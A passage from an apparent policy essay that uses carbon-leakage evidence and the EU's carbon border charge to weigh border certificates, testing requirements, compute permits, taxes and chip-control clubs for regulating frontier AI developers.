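| Forecast leakage rate | Without border charges | With border charges |
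|---|---|---|
| Average | 14% | 6% |
| Typical range | 5% to 25% | −5% to 15% |
| Full range | 2% to 41% | −41% to 27% |

Border charges lowered leakage in every like-for-like comparison. With other assumptions held constant, they reduced it by 6 percentage points, slightly less than the gap between the two averages. Leakage also fell as more countries joined the climate coalition, as it does in the earlier sales model when a standard covers more firms.

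These rates are far below the 67% in the example of three AI developers. One reason is that a factory can cut emissions without cutting sales. Suppose European steelmakers reduce emissions by 100 tonnes, 80 by using cleaner furnaces and 20 by selling less steel. If equally dirty foreign rivals replace two-thirds of the lost sales, their emissions rise by 13 tonnes, a leakage rate of 13%. A safety standard that mostly makes each use of a model safer would have low leakage for the same reason.

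Most studies of the EU's emissions market, which opened in 2005, have found no leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) studied trade in manufactured goods and found no evidence that the market had moved emissions abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no shift in emissions from their European operations to the rest of the world. Colmer and colleagues found that French manufacturers in the scheme cut emissions by 14% to 16%, with no sign that they had outsourced their dirtiest work. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) did find evidence of leakage under a different policy, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol climate treaty. Countries with binding targets under the treaty imported about 8% more carbon in goods from countries without targets.

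Researchers measured a much milder policy than many modellers assumed. The EU gave heavy industry most of its emission allowances for free, and an allowance cost less than €10 for much of the 2010s. A steelmaker that emitted a million tonnes and received 900,000 free allowances would have paid €800,000 for the rest at €8 each. With no free allowances and a price of €75 each, it would pay €75 million.

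Forecasts also include leakage through fuel prices, which comparisons of companies or industries cannot detect because a lower world price affects all of them. Resources for the Future points out that when production does move, the cause may be growing demand in Asia or expensive gas in Europe rather than the carbon price. The absence of measured leakage is therefore good evidence about rules that impose a small burden, but weak evidence about more burdensome ones. Even if nobody switches developers after an owner requires two weeks of testing, people might still switch if the owner stopped training.

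### How the EU charges for imported carbon

The EU created its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) to replace free allowances as protection against foreign competition, according to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026). Since 1 January 2026, the full rules have applied to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. A company that imports more than 50 tonnes of these goods a year must hand over one certificate for each chargeable tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases.

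The calculation starts with embedded emissions, which are the gases released in making the product and some of its ingredients. The foreign producer measures them by the EU's method and an independent verifier checks the result. If the producer does not follow the method, the importer has to use default values, as CMS's *CBAM implementation package published and proposals for future expansion* explains. The importer then makes two deductions:

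Certificates due = embedded emissions − adjustment for free allowances − credit for carbon prices paid abroad

The first deduction keeps importers from paying for emissions that a European producer could still release for free. It shrinks each year along with the free allowances, and both end in 2034 under the existing schedule. The second prevents charging twice for the same emissions. According to Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, it counts only what the producer paid after rebates and free permits, and an independent certifier must confirm the amount unless the importer uses a default price. Qualifying schemes include those in China, India, Turkey and Britain.

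The price of a certificate follows the average auction price of European allowances. It was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. Suppose an importer brought in 1,000 tonnes of steel that quarter, and making each tonne released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2026, an efficient European plant gets free allowances for 97.5% of 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The foreign producer has already paid €7,536 in carbon tax, which is worth 100 certificates if the average price for the year is also €75.36.

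| Step | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Embedded emissions: 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 |
| Free allowances: 1,000 × 1.4 × 97.5% | −1,365 |
| Carbon tax paid abroad | −100 |
| Certificates due | 535 |

The importer owes €40,318, or about €40 per tonne of steel. Once free allowances end, the charge on the same shipment would be about €143 per tonne. If the producer had no verified data and the default value was 2.5 tonnes, the 2026 bill would be €85,534 before any credit. A reasonably clean producer therefore gains by having its emissions verified.

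Importers cannot buy CBAM certificates until 1 February 2027, and they have until 30 September that year to cover their 2026 imports (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). It is therefore too early to say whether the charge reduces leakage. Its strength may also change, because in July the Commission proposed more free allowances for industry (Neder, 2026, *EU ETS amendments*).

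The EU has already found that a foreign company can avoid the charge on steel by turning it into a simple steel product before shipping it. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028, though both institutions still have to adopt the deal. The additions would raise the yearly value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The deal also allows temporary exemptions if prices rise sharply.

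### An AI version

A public owner can set conditions for the firms it controls and for their contracts, but only a state can charge for imports or block them. Congress would also have to regulate the owned firm's domestic rivals before imposing requirements on foreign models. If only the owned developer had to test its models, requiring tests of foreign models would treat them worse than most American ones.

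A foreign model can enter the country in three forms, and each needs someone within reach of the law to answer for it.

| What crosses the border | Who answers for it | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The cloud provider or company that runs them | One exact file, identified by a digital fingerprint |
| Online access to a model abroad | The developer's local agent or reseller | The model version and the screening software around it |
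| A product built on a model | The company that first sells it in the country | The model inside and any changes to it |

The certificate would state that the model had passed set tests for dangerous abilities and that its safeguards had withstood attack for a set number of hours. Government-licensed evaluators would run the tests, and the regulator would repeat some without warning. If a developer refused testing, the regulator would apply the equivalent of a default value by assuming that its model was as dangerous as the worst known model of similar ability. Tests by a trusted foreign agency would count, much as a carbon price paid abroad does.

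The third row of the table could cover almost any modern product, from cars to toys. The EU's test for adding goods to CBAM suggests a way to narrow the coverage. It selects products for which carbon makes up at least 5% of the cost, imports supply at least 10% of the market, and production releases at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An AI regulator could start with products that let users give a powerful model open-ended instructions, and leave out toys that use only a few fixed phrases.

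The penalty for non-compliance could be a charge or a ban. The earlier sales model illustrates the effect of a charge. Suppose one American developer competes with two foreign developers in an American market and a separate foreign market of equal size, and the standard costs the American developer 12 per unit in both. Without a border charge, the American developer sells 18 fewer units and its rivals sell 12 more, so leakage is 67%. With a charge of 12 per unit on the rivals' American sales, the rivals lose 6 units in America and gain 6 abroad, so leakage is zero. If the foreign market is twice as large, leakage is 29% even with the charge, because the charge does not protect the American developer's sales abroad.

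Carbon policy also has coverage gaps. In *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014), Branger and Quirion found that refunding carbon costs on exports was among the most effective ways to reduce leakage. A government could similarly pay for testing the models its developers sell abroad. Exempting those models from testing would defeat the purpose, since a dangerous model sold abroad can still harm people at home.

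A charge also lets a rich developer pay and carry on. That is acceptable for carbon emissions, because the revenue can pay for an equal reduction elsewhere, and perhaps for everyday harms such as fraud. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the regulator should ban its sale until it passes, and fine any reseller that ignores the ban.

Developers might respond by certifying a safer model for the American market and selling a riskier one everywhere else. Steelmakers can do something similar by sending their cleanest steel to Europe, a practice called reshuffling. Resources for the Future notes that using company or country averages for emissions would prevent this, but would ignore the actual emissions from producing each shipment. The AI equivalent would be to certify every model a company sells anywhere before allowing any of them into the United States.

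### Where carbon is a poor guide

#### Risk has no tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a regulator can add up tonnes and put one price on them. AI risk has no comparable unit. Test scores depend on how hard the testers try, and a small amount of further training can change them. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider taxes on a wide range of AI harms and conclude that some, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. Electricity and water are much easier to tax because utilities already meter them, but their use measures a different harm. A pass-or-fail requirement avoids false precision, although someone still has to choose the pass mark.

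#### Free weights have no sale

A 10% charge on a free download raises no money. The law could reach companies that run the weights commercially, including cloud providers, but not a person who downloads them onto a private machine. CBAM's 50-tonne threshold exempts about 90% of importers and still covers about 99% of the emissions. A similar exemption would work for AI harms that grow with use, but not for a catastrophe that needs only one user, because that user may fall below the threshold.

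#### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a country from treating imports worse than its own products or favouring one trading partner over another, with exceptions for health and national security. A dispute about shrimp shows how such exceptions can work. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals judges ruled against the ban because the United States had applied it rigidly and unevenly. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that allowed comparable foreign methods. An AI rule that accepted equivalent foreign tests would therefore be easier to defend than one that required American testers.

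Online access to a model is probably a service rather than a good, and a country's WTO obligations on services depend largely on what it has promised for each sector. A customs duty on downloads would conflict with WTO members' pledge, first made in 1998 and repeatedly renewed, not to put such duties on electronic transmissions. A testing requirement would avoid that conflict.

Even a lawful measure can cause resentment. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected to CBAM because the EU imposed it without their agreement, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). A poorer country whose developers could not afford American tests would have a similar complaint. Free testing for small developers could partly address it.

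#### Harm without an import

A testing requirement for AI models sold in the United States would not cover models sold only abroad, even though a foreign hacker can use one to attack an American hospital. The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) has the same limit. It does not cover steel that India both makes and uses, even though the emissions warm Europe too. But the EU can influence the part of Indian production that it buys. A developer with few American customers may leave the market instead of testing its models, and the United States would then have no such influence over it.

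### Permits, taxes and clubs

A government could cap the total amount of frontier training instead of acting at the border. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes tradable permits for compute. A regulator would limit the compute available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits to use it. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so careful developers would need fewer permits for the same run.

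Suppose one permit covers 10^24 operations and costs $500,000, and two developers each plan a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The careful one has a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 100 permits and pays $50 million. The careless one has a multiplier of 2, so it needs 400 permits and pays $200 million. It would save money by adopting safeguards that earned it the lower multiplier, as long as they cost less than $150 million.

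Under a fixed cap, a public owner's restraint may not reduce total risk-weighted training. If the owner makes the careful developer cancel its run, that developer can sell its 100 permits to the careless one. Because of the multiplier, the permits allow the careless developer only 5 × 10^25 extra operations, a quarter of what the careful one gave up. The owner could prevent this extra training by cancelling the permits instead of letting the firm sell them.

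Pirlot argues that leakage cannot raise total emissions when a binding ceiling covers every country. An American cap on training would not offer that protection, because developers elsewhere could expand without permits. Christoph also warns that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split their training to stay below the threshold. The cap would have to shrink by about two-thirds a year to offset better algorithms.

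A tax may be easier to pass than a permit system. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while other bills often need 60 votes in the Senate. Senate rules restrict this route to measures that mainly concern the budget, so it might allow a charge on untested models but probably not a testing requirement. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies could move their computing to places with lower taxes.

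*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. This would reduce reshuffling, because a country could not qualify by overseeing only the models it exported. But it could shut out a careful developer because its government was lax.

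O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with one another and with countries that might otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the rules, partly by controlling access to chips. This resembles the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on goods from non-members. Nordhaus calculated in 2015 that even small tariffs could hold a large club together.

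Controlling the supply of chips gives a club more power over foreign developers than controlling access to its customers. Suppose a foreign developer earns $50 million a year from sales to club members and spends $1 billion a year on chips that only those members can supply. It might give up the sales to avoid a costly standard, but it could not easily do without the chips. Chip controls would also cover models that the developer never exported, which a border charge cannot do.

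That power depends on members refusing profitable chip sales, and it would weaken as China made better chips. A club that offered China membership on the same terms would cover more of the frontier than one designed to exclude it, but members would need a way to check that Chinese regulators enforced the standard.
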